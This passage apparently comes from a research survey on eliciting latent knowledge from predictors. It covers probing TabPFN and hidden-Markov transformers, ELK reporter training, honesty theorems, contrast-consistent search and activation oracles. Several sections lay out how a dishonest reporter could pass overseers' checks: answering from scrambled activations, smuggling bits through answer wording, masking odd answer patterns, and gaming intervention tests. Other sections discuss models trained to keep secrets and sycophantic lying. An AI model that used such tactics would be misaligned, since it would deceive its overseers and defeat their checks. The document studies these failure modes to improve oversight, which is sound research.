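The two groups measured different hidden quantities, which could explain their disagreement. A predictor that compares examples needs information about how quickly the function varies, but not the coefficients of a linear rule. So if TabPFN mostly compares examples, as its voting behavior suggests, we would expect it to have a shared encoding of frequency but not of α.

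Some evidence also suggests that TabPFN encodes more than it needs to compare rows. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct causal graphs from the second version's activations and found the causal information concentrated in the middle layers. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* (2026) probed the same version's attention weights and found that six attention heads together revealed information about which column causes which that no single head did. However, a trained decoder may do some of the causal inference itself, and probes like these do not test whether TabPFN uses the graph.

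Differences in method could also account for the conflict. Averaging over rows removes their order, while joining them end to end makes the probe depend on an arbitrary order. TabPFN 2.5 also rescales the outcome column to a standard variance. If the earlier version does the same, the coefficient pairs (1, 2) and (10, 20) produce identical data after rescaling, so no probe could tell them apart across separate datasets. In the merged table, one rescaling applies to every pair, so their sizes remain comparable. This fits the pattern of failure and success that Gupta and colleagues found, but can't fully explain it. If α, β and both inputs come from independent standard normal distributions, rescaling divides each coefficient by √(α² + β²), and the best possible R² for α is still π/4, or about 0.79.

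Column labels are another possible cause. TabPFN labels each column by adding a perturbation to its embedding, so that it can tell the columns apart. If the perturbations differ between runs, the coefficient of x could be tied to a different label each time. A sine wave has only one input column, so frequency doesn't have this problem.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026; a different Gupta) also obtained a negative result in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*. They compared TabPFN 2.5's activations on data from the rule y = ab + c with its activations when b was zero, so that y = c. They averaged the difference over many samples, but adding this average to the activations for new samples had no effect on the forecasts. The average pointed in a similar direction in two independent sets of samples, but it was about 300 times smaller than the individual differences. They conclude that TabPFN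 works out the rule afresh from each set of examples and has no fixed direction for it. This is consistent with the failure to read coefficients across datasets, although they tested only one rule and one way of choosing the direction.

### How the choice of probe affects the answer

A probe can also find a direction that the network ignores. *Pretty Linear Liars* gives the reason in one formula. Take the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated with one another. The weight that a linear probe places on one of them is

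w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0. Suppose one component has variance 4 and covariance 2 with the target, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe depends mainly on a component that hardly moves. With λ/n = 0.01 they are 0.50 and 0.10.

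In the Mess3 network from the 2024 belief-state experiment, the ordinary probe read the belief with a mean squared error of 0.0001, while a penalized probe's error was about 40 times larger. But when the researchers tried to steer the network to a chosen belief using the ordinary probe's directions, the forecasts barely changed and had an error of 0.21 against the correct forecasts for that belief. Using the penalized probe's directions reduced the error to 0.002. The ordinary probe also read the belief accurately on held-out sequences, so testing a probe on new data doesn't reveal the problem.

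So the network does use the belief, but the most accurate probe missed the directions the network uses. The failed steering of TabPFN may have a similar explanation, because an averaged difference can also miss the directions a network uses.

### An experiment that could decide

To settle the disagreement, researchers could put both kinds of hidden quantity, a coefficient and a frequency, in the same data. Each dataset might follow y = αx + sin(2πft), with new values of α and f. They would run one version of TabPFN on thousands of these datasets, average the activations over rows, and train penalized linear probes for f and for α rescaled as TabPFN rescales y. They would test both probes on new datasets and repeat everything with random weights. If the probe for f succeeded and the probe for α failed, the disagreement would likely be due to the kind of quantity, which would favor the view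 that predictors don't encode quantities they can do without. If both succeeded, the original failure with coefficients probably came from the joined vectors or the normalization.

The researchers would then have to change α in the activations without changing f. Because they know the rule, they could calculate the forecast implied by the changed α and compare it with the network's output. They should patch the same directions that the probe reads, so that the probing and patching results concern the same representation. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) already does this in a small language model, using one eight-dimensional subspace both to decode a candidate algorithm's beliefs and to patch them from one sequence into another.

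### Forcing a hidden state

An experiment on hidden Markov models already compares a patched network with an exact answer. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 small transformers to predict sequences from processes with four hidden states and six symbols. All the processes moved between states in the same way, but in some, each state emitted characteristic symbols, while in others all the states emitted nearly the same mixture. Every network came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the exact Bayesian forecaster.

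X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and calculated each cluster's center. He then replaced the activation at the twelfth position of new sequences with the center for a chosen state. If the process were in that state, the next symbol would follow the state's emission probabilities, which X had set. The table gives the KL divergence, in nats, between the network's forecast and those probabilities.

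| Overlap between the states' symbols | No patch | Center for the chosen state | Center for a wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Large | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

With small or medium overlap, inserting the chosen state moves the forecast more than halfway to the exact answer, and inserting a wrong state makes it slightly worse. With large overlap, inserting either state helps equally, so the network's response doesn't depend on which state is inserted. Any difference would be small in that case, because the states lead to almost the same forecasts.

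Much of the remaining error of 0.323 comes from the target, which requires the network to act as if it were certain of the state when it never has grounds to be. The forecast comes before the symbol appears, and the process never enters its first state with probability above 0.7, so an exact Bayesian observer never gives that state more than 0.7. With small overlap, even that observer's most confident forecast is about 0.18 nats from the target. For the fourth state, the highest possible probability is only 0.25.

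Ehrlich and colleagues avoided this difficulty by inserting beliefs that a different sequence would have produced. For a pair of interacting agents, replacing the belief about one agent moved the forecast about 98% of the way from the forecast without an effective patch to the Bayesian forecast for the new belief. Inserting part of the new belief produced an intermediate forecast, as expected if the network computes its forecasts from the belief instead of looking them up. A cluster's center may not resemble any real activation, so X swapped activations between actual sequences. When overlap was small, a swap between sequences assigned to the same state changed the forecast by 0.009 nats, compared with 0.236 nats for sequences assigned to different states.

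Results from the same networks show that decodability alone is poor evidence. A linear probe recovered the exact Bayesian beliefs from the trained activations with an R² of 0.78 to 0.93, but it did about equally well on an untrained transformer. With medium overlap, a probe that received only the last four symbols had less than half the error. Frequency was hard to decode from DVA-PFN with random weights, but these beliefs were still easy to decode from a random network, probably because a belief about the current state depends mostly on the last few symbols and a weighted sum can approximate it. The interventions are therefore the main evidence that training made these networks use something like a hidden state. They cover only one position and one layer, and X had to specify the number of states for the clustering method.

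Large language models give similar results on sequences from hidden Markov models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long sequences from 40 such processes. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, and inserting a different belief shifted the model's forecast of the next symbol toward the forecast that belief implied. They fitted a separate probe to each sequence, but probes tested on other sequences from the same process did about as well, except in one family of processes at some settings. It is not yet known whether the part of the belief that matters only for later symbols affects the model's forecasts of those symbols.

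The table compares these studies on the three properties. "Shared" means one probe, or one set of directions, worked on inputs not used to fit it. For hidden Markov models this is a fairly weak requirement, because the new sequences come from the same process as the old ones.

| Study | Hidden quantity and network | Decodable | Used | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Frequency, seven PFNs | Yes, far better than with random weights | Probably, in the four networks tested | Yes, across datasets |
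| Gupta and colleagues | Linear coefficients, TabPFN v2 | Within one table, perhaps through signatures | Not tested | No, but the method may be at fault |
| *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* | Presence of a product, TabPFN 2.5 | Not tested with a probe | No effect from steering | No transfer to new samples |
| Mittal and colleagues | Alchemy's rules, ordinary transformer | Not established | No successful swap found | Not tested |
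| *Pretty Linear Liars* | Belief state, Mess3 transformer | Yes | Yes, but not along the ordinary probe's directions | Yes, across sequences |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Beliefs about interacting agents, small transformers | Yes | Yes, for most of the effect, but not in every process | Yes, across sequences |
| X | Hidden state, small transformers | Yes, but about as well without training | Yes, unless the states' symbols overlap heavily | Yes, across sequences |
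| Balcells and colleagues | Belief state, six language models | Yes | Yes, for the next symbol | Mostly, across sequences from one process |

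## Whether a reporter can be trained to tell what the predictor infers

In the PFN and hidden Markov experiments, researchers could check every probe against answers they had calculated. The overseers of the vault can't do this, and on the cases they can label, a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers, so training must favor the translator on some basis other than its answers. Many proposals penalize reporters that take many parameters to specify or many steps to run, in the hope that looking up what the predictor has inferred takes fewer of these than imitating a person.

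### Where the fact is and what it costs to report

The two kinds of reporter do different work:

direct translation = finding and converting the relevant activations + any inference the predictor has not done

human simulation = reading the predicted footage + inferring what a person would infer from it

Which total is smaller depends on what the predictor has done with the hidden fact. The predictor in the table is a Bayes net with 10¹³ nodes, an example size from Christiano and colleagues. The other figures are invented.

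| The hidden fact | Work for a direct translator | Steps | Steps to simulate a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one readable place | Add up 1,000 weighted activations | 10³ | 10⁹ |
| Scattered | Examine 1% of the nodes | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ |
| Never computed | Infer it from scratch | perhaps 10¹³ | 10⁹ |

Storing a fact in one readable place favors translation, because the reporter can then be small. The linear map that recovered beliefs about Mess3 from 64 activations contains only 195 numbers, while a human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the situation and run it to answer even one question. Translation could lose this advantage if the predictor also modeled people, because the reporter might then find what a viewer would believe as easily as it finds information about the diamond. Modeling people helps much more in predicting ordinary text than in predicting footage of an empty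 vault.

Training a reporter is harder when facts are scattered through the predictor. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, published in March 2022, describes a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in some internal language. The position of a claim about the diamond might depend on the order in which the predictor noticed other things. A reporter that reads a fixed set of activations would miss the claim, so a translator has to search for it. That search takes longer as the predictor grows, while simulating a person takes the same amount of computation.

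Christiano and colleagues make a similar comparison for their Game of Life example, where people think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as a small one that moves diagonally. A human simulator needs only rules for how these objects behave. A direct translator has to store the exact arrangement of cells that makes up each kind and check for it cell by cell. This is trivial for an object of five cells but not for one of a million, while the simulator's rule that the object moves diagonally is equally short for both.

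A predictor may also encode the same fact differently for different inputs. If it tracks some regions of the Game of Life cell by cell and others as whole objects, a reporter needs a separate translation for each format. When the predictor rarely uses one of the formats, a translation for it adds a lot to the reporter's size but improves few training answers. Training may then produce a reporter that translates the common format and simulates a person for the rare one. The overseers could not tell which of its answers reported what the predictor had inferred.

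### The hope of reusing inference

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a translator could be faster than a human simulator even when the predictor is very large. By the time the reporter receives a question, the predictor has finished its inference, and a translator can reuse the result. A human simulator has to start again from the footage. If the footage is hard to interpret, this could take far more than a billion steps, and a translator that needs 10¹¹ steps might still be faster.

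For this to affect training, the questions must be hard to answer from the footage, yet people must be sure of the answers. A person can create such questions by operating the vault, trying to fool other people, and then labeling the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would get this case wrong, but one that reasons with human concepts and checks all 100 would get it right, and the compute needed for 100 checks doesn't grow with the predictor. The translator probably couldn't answer much harder questions either, such as what an encrypted message says. ARC leaves open whether somebody could design questions that only a translator can answer with little compute.

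Even a predictor that works out the truth may first work out what people will believe. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, the predictor can infer that a viewer will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly can stop at that point and say "safe".

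### When there is nothing to translate

A translator can't reuse an inference that the predictor never made. If a thief loops the camera's footage, the predictor need not track the diamond to predict what the camera will show. A reporter that says where the diamond really is would then have to work out for itself what the thief did among the locks and traps. A human simulator would only have to report the diamond shown in the predicted footage, so every penalty on size or time would favor it.

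With enough correct labels, training could still produce an accurate reporter. For example, a reporter trained on exact values could learn to calculate the posterior's standard deviation, 0.13, from the counting network's 7 and 10. But the reporter would then be a new inference network that takes activations as its input, and it would not be eliciting knowledge from the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues judge whether a predictor knows something by asking whether its output on the particular input scores better in the real world than it would if the other answer were true. With the loop running, the same forecast would score equally well whether the diamond was gone or still on its pedestal. So the predictor doesn't know about the theft in their sense, which means a reporter that says "safe" here has not hidden anything and could solve ELK while leaving the owner uninformed.

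The prospects are better for detecting tampering, since the predictor needs to represent the loop to forecast the footage. Christiano and colleagues point out that overseers could reject every plan that involves tampering if they knew only whether the camera shows what is really happening. This is probably the most useful question to ask a reporter, but it helps only with events that affect the sensors. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake outside the camera's view, and nothing later depends on the swap, the camera is working properly and the predictor can forecast the footage without representing the swap.

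### How complex can a translator be?

People who work on ELK disagree about how large a translator might have to be relative to the predictor. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on its absolute size, but there is an argument for a limit relative to the predictor's size. If a predictor knows only the facts it uses to lower its loss, then it already contains the machinery that computes them. A translator should then need at most about the same amount of machinery, plus a fixed amount for human concepts.

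Such a limit would make it practical to train the predictor and translator together, but it wouldn't make the translator simpler than a human simulator. Suppose a translator needs only 0.1% as many bits as the predictor, and a human simulator needs a billion bits. The human simulator is then simpler than the translator whenever the predictor exceeds a trillion bits.

The limit also excludes anything the predictor hasn't worked out, even if it follows from what the predictor represents. A predictor might use the positions of the diamond and the walls without working out whether the diamond is inside the walls. That step is easy, but others could take any amount of further calculation. If these consequences count as knowledge, a translator can need far more computation than the predictor. Excluding them makes ELK easier to solve, but the solution then covers fewer of the questions people want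 to ask.

The Game of Life seems to violate even the relative limit. Its rules fit in three sentences, so a predictor can be short, while a translator has to store the arrangement of a million cells. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reporter could instead describe an object indirectly, as whatever arrangement behaves as people expect, and then search for one that fits. This description is short, but the search may be very slow. They also warn that a loose description might let the search return a human simulator.

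### Reporters that pass the tests

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for telling the two kinds of reporter apart and paid a total of $274,000 for 56 of them. None solved the problem in the worst case, but the counterexamples show that some natural tests establish little.

Several proposals start from two situations with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, while a direct translator gives different answers, so overseers might reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the state as a random seed. Suppose a person watching the footage would think the diamond is 95% likely to be safe. The reporter scrambles the activations into a number between 0 and 1, and answers "stolen"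 if the number is below 0.05. Its answers vary with the activations and fit a person's uncertainty, but they have nothing to do with the diamond. It makes no mistakes on the training cases, where people are certain, and would do just as well with a predictor that had never computed anything about the diamond.

Other proposals reward answers that help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers might not help much, but a reporter that can phrase each answer in two ways can send 100 bits through the wording alone of a hundred answers. Even if overseers allowed only "yes" and "no", the reporter could still send information through its answers to questions nobody can check, such as questions about what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

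Christiano and colleagues also consider checking many answers for odd patterns. Suppose some harmless-looking action, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly, often corrupts the camera. When the action occurs, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't understand the mechanism and think the two explanations are equally unlikely. A human simulator therefore splits the safe-looking cases between them, reporting tampering in 25% of all cases, a successful defense in 25%, and almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. A direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defense in 1%, without this conflict between them.

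This test uses a real difference between the two reporters, but a dishonest reporter could learn to adjust its answers until the suspicious pattern disappeared. It would need to know where people's expectations are wrong, but it may not need the full predictor to find out. A model twice as large as the human one might reveal enough errors and would still be tiny compared with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and they still consider consistency checks among the most promising approaches.

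### What Friedl and colleagues proved

Friedl and colleagues make the problem precise with causal influence diagrams, which are causal Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and payoffs. One diagram describes the real environment. Another describes the agent's subjective model, meaning the environment as the agent believes it to be. An answer is truthful if it matches the real environment. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if no other value is more probable in the agent's own model, given what the agent observes, o:

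Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every value y′

In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Neither the system nor its developers observe sunshine. If the system's model gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2, then "sunny" is the honest answer even if the day was foggy. For an agent that is capable enough and has enough information, the honest answers are also the true ones, so developers could teach honesty by rewarding true answers, but they can reward only the answers they believe to be true.

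Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and always overlooks one kind of bug, which occurs in 2% of the pieces. An agent that predicts the engineer's labels scores 100%, while one that reports the bug scores 98%. Every agent with the best possible score is therefore dishonest about that bug. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a broader term for the human simulator. Random mistakes do not have this effect, because the best guess about the label is then usually still the best guess about the code.

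Theorem 5.2 assumes that the engineer labels every training example correctly but would mislabel some other code, such as code written to hide a flaw. An agent that says whether the code is correct then earns the same reward on every training example as an evaluation simulator, which says what the engineer would say. If the training method does not favor either of two agents that do equally well, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

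"May" here describes what the developers cannot rule out. A method counts as indifferent if, for all they know, it could return any agent that is optimal in training. The conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption and gives no probability. The theorem would still apply to a method that nearly always produced honest agents if nobody could rule out the exception. One way to break the indifference is to compare the sizes of the translator and the simulator. If training favors small reporters, the translator is more likely when the hidden fact is readable, and the simulator is more likely when the fact is scattered.

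### What the theorem takes for granted

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. These assumptions exclude the mismatch of concepts behind most of ARC's counterexamples. The simplification is reasonable for an impossibility result, because honesty is not guaranteed even under these favorable conditions.

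It matters more for whether a predictor has anything to report. The proof of Theorem 5.2 constructs an agent with a correct model of the environment, including the hidden variables, and shows that training could select it. This proves the theorem but doesn't show that an amortized predictor has such a model. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world. If a predictor has no variable for the diamond, their definition doesn't classify any answer about it as honest or dishonest.

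They support the assumption with Richens and Everitt's theorem about agents that act almost optimally under a very wide range of changes. In the weather example, such an agent would learn that the wind gauge had jammed at zero and infer the wind from the other measurements. Many amortized networks, such as those Mittal and colleagues trained on straight lines, fall far short of this standard. The theorem also concerns what an agent's choices determine, which can be much more than the network computes on any one run.

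After seven heads in ten tosses, the counting network forecasts 0.67. If its subjective model is a coin with a uniform prior, the most probable bias to the nearest hundredth is 0.70, so "0.70" is the honest answer by the definition. But the network never computes that number, so a reporter would have to divide 7 by 10 itself. This makes no difference under the definition, because every agent is assumed to make full use of its model. The same weights also produce the right forecasts for the urn, so the network's forecasts don't determine which subjective model to attribute to it.

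The theorem also applies only when feedback depends solely on behavior. It still covers a reporter that reads the predictor's activations if training scores only the reporter's answers. To avoid the theorem, feedback has to depend on internal processing, such as how much computation the reporter does or which activations it uses. Friedl and colleagues leave such methods to future work, and ARC told entrants to its contest that a solution would probably need such a method.

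Abram Demski's entry was of this kind. The overseers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer from "safe" to "stolen". They then rerun the later parts of the predictor and check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A dishonest reporter could pass this check by monitoring a few activations and, whenever someone alters them, answering every question as a person would if the diamond were gone.

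Overseers could catch this trick by also checking the predictor's forecasts, as in the patching experiments. If the camera is working and the changed activations represent the diamond, the forecast should now show an empty pedestal. If they represent only a signal, the forecast footage should stay the same. But when the camera is showing a looped recording, the footage should stay the same in either case, so this check fails where overseers most need it.

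## What has been read out of language models

Language models are the predictors people most want to question, but nobody can calculate the posterior that a perfect one would have for ordinary text. Balcells and colleagues could check six of them against exact beliefs only because they had written the hidden Markov models that produced the sequences. Martingale tests can reveal inconsistent forecasts but don't supply the right ones. Researchers working with ordinary text therefore compare a probe's output with what people know to be true. This can count an accurate probe as wrong, because a perfect predictor trained on misleading text should sometimes reach a false conclusion.

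Training text also states many facts outright, so a language model's weights hold many conclusions that people have already written down. Suppose a model reads a detective story up to the last chapter. If the story is famous, the model may recall the murderer's name from reviews in its training data, whereas with a new story it has only the clues. A probe might find the name in both cases, but only finding it in the new story would show that the network had learned to infer hidden facts by learning to predict text.

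### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read a model's knowledge without using any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both, then subtracts the average over all the "Yes" texts from one and the average over all the "No" texts from the other, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average of

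[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes giving both a probability near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't change if the probe swaps true and false, so Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling was more accurate on the test questions.

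Burns and colleagues tried the method on six models and ten datasets, which included movie reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. One model had already trained on nine of the datasets. Averaged over the other five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. They also put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most of the models were robust to this, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS applied to UnifiedQA's activations was 83.8% accurate with the wrong answers in the prompt and 82.1% without them.

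Probes could therefore decode something closely related to the right answer from the models. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on others, so this information was partly shared across datasets. These tests do not show whether the models used it.

### Consistent features that are not knowledge

Herrmann and Levinstein, who later proposed criteria for belief, published an early critique of existing lie-detection probes in 2023. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) summarizes them as arguing that these probes fail on new kinds of statement and probably don't track a model's beliefs. They found, for example, that probes trained on sentences without "not" failed on the negated versions.

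*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reproduced this failure and traced it to particular layers. It scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on simple affirmative sentences had a nearly perfect AUROC on such sentences but one near 0 on negated sentences, where they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. A plausible reason is that these layers represent whether two things go together, as Paris and France do in the false sentence "Paris is not in France." Probes trained the same way on middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

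A more basic objection comes from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), which proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies the CCS loss perfectly. For example, a probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of words, and the reverse for all others, has a loss of zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute such a feature or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

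In one experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, movie reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy at telling whether the review was positive fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict it. In a third version, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, but almost half the probes still learned to predict her opinion of the texts those views concerned.

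The quality of the review still appeared in the activations, as a smaller division within the two main clusters. The right answer was therefore decodable, but the loss did not favor it over a more prominent feature. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that taking the main direction of difference between the two texts works about 97 to 98% as well as CCS, which suggests that logical consistency contributed little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which proposes a repair, attributes the problem to the same assumption, that truth will be the most prominent difference left after normalization.

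The theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't cover CCS, which trains on activations instead of behavior, but CCS has a similar problem. Representing what a character thinks would help a language model predict what people write, and those thoughts are as consistent as the truth. CCS could therefore find a probe that reports the character's thoughts, which would be a kind of human simulator.

### Right answers behind wrong ones

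Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe trained with labels where a model answers correctly still works where the model answers wrongly. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded the correct answer if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and a systematic mistake if "Bob" appeared. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a result only if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one, so for 21 + 34 he accepts 65, while Alice accepts 55.

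In the hardest test, a probe was trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method predicted the correct answer with an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to follow Bob had an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained and tested on Alice's questions had 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the difference between those two. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

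These results depended on the layer. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Using CCS, which doesn't need labels, didn't help either. It recovered 54% of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the data.

The correct answer was decodable on Bob's prompts, and its encoding was largely shared with Alice's. Bob's answers probably used it on some tasks but not others. On the addition task, computing Bob's answer requires the true sum. In another dataset, the task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". The best probe recovered 86% of the difference on this task, compared with 81% on addition, so the correct answer remained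 readable even where Bob's answer didn't require it.

However, the quirky models had been taught what they needed to know. Pretraining gave them much of the relevant knowledge, and fine-tuning rewarded the correct answer whenever Alice appeared. A network that answers for both characters can compute the correct answer every time and select near the end whether to output it. The experiment shows that this knowledge remains in the network even when the output contradicts it. Unlike these models, the vault's predictor was never trained to give outputs that depended on where the diamond really was, so it may have no suppressed answer to recover.

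Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong answers without translating anything. They recorded a probe's output at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a Gaussian distribution to these outputs, and flagged questions that departed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The name "Bob" did not appear in the data used to fit the detector, so part of its success might come from the name itself. But it did worse on datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it mainly responded to the change in behavior. A warning that the predictor is working in an unusual way would be useful to overseers even without an explanation.

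### Answers that a model can rank but not give

Quirky models give wrong answers because researchers trained them to. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) examines whether ordinary models also hold more factual knowledge than they express. It measures knowledge of a fact as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output or from a linear probe on its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks the answers better than any output-based score.

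One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The table gives scores from Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters.

| Candidate answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
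| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gekhman and colleagues asked each of three models about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

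The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it was trained on about 2,000 labeled questions and the output-based scores had no training. Gekhman and colleagues kept the tested facts out of the probe's training data, so it could not have memorized the answers. But it could have learned how correct answers tend to look in the activations, and an output head trained on the same labels might narrow the gap.

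The probe could thus decode whether an answer was correct, even for questions it had not trained on. The models evidently used this information little when generating text, and somewhat more when asked whether an answer was true. If a fact is explicit only when the network's own later layers can read it, much of this knowledge was not explicit while the model was writing. The probe also needs somebody to supply the candidate answer, so overseers who never thought of a looped recording could not use it to rank that explanation. All these facts come from a public database, so the models could have recalled them from text.

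A model's output can still be good evidence of belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single degree of belief from a model's answers and find that it usefully predicts how highly capable models respond to new prompts.

### Asking a second model

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take activations from another copy of the same model and answer questions about them in words. It was trained on about a million examples: questions about the instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement was true, and requests for the words just before or after those that produced the activations.

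Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on activations from models that researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets, a kind of model absent from its training. The secrets came from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another, the models followed coded instructions in the prompt, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

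The hinting models must use the secret word to choose their hints, since a hint for "gold" would not suit "moon". *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) found one such word with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to earlier layers. While the model gave hints for "smile", the probability of that word rose sharply around layers 30 to 37. But methods that don't read activations can often extract these secrets too. The best of them had the model complete a user's message beginning "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the methods that don't read activations on only two of the three secret-keeping tests.

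A harder problem is that an oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer as any reader of the text would. It would give the same answer as an oracle that had read the model's conclusions, just as a human simulator gives the same answer as a direct translator. The test with coded instructions can't rule this out, because a capable oracle could recover the instructions and decode them. Karvonen and colleagues addressed the problem by fine-tuning models on facts about 100 invented people and giving the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. The oracle identified details such as a favorite food about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an open model without oracle training.

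These scores are low, but the models' own knowledge of the invented people depended on how the question was asked. They answered more than 80% of direct questions correctly but scored near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The models may have no encoding of the facts that serves both kinds of question, in which case no reporter could find one.

Karvonen and colleagues add that their oracle often guesses wrongly and that they did not train it to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improves the training data and uses activations from several layers, but it still describes text reconstruction as an obstacle to evaluation. It also reports that further training on specific tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. Research on oracles has so far shown that secrets taught to a model can sometimes be decoded without a separate probe for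 each one, but not that a reporter can find conclusions a model reached on its own.

### Truth probes in new contexts

An overseer would want to use a truth probe in contexts unlike those where people could label the answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this. Probes were nearly perfect in the domain where they were trained, and those trained on any of five types of true and false statement worked well on the other four. But they failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model tells people what they want to hear. Probes trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying did much worse than guessing on the five ordinary types, with an AUROC of about 0.28.

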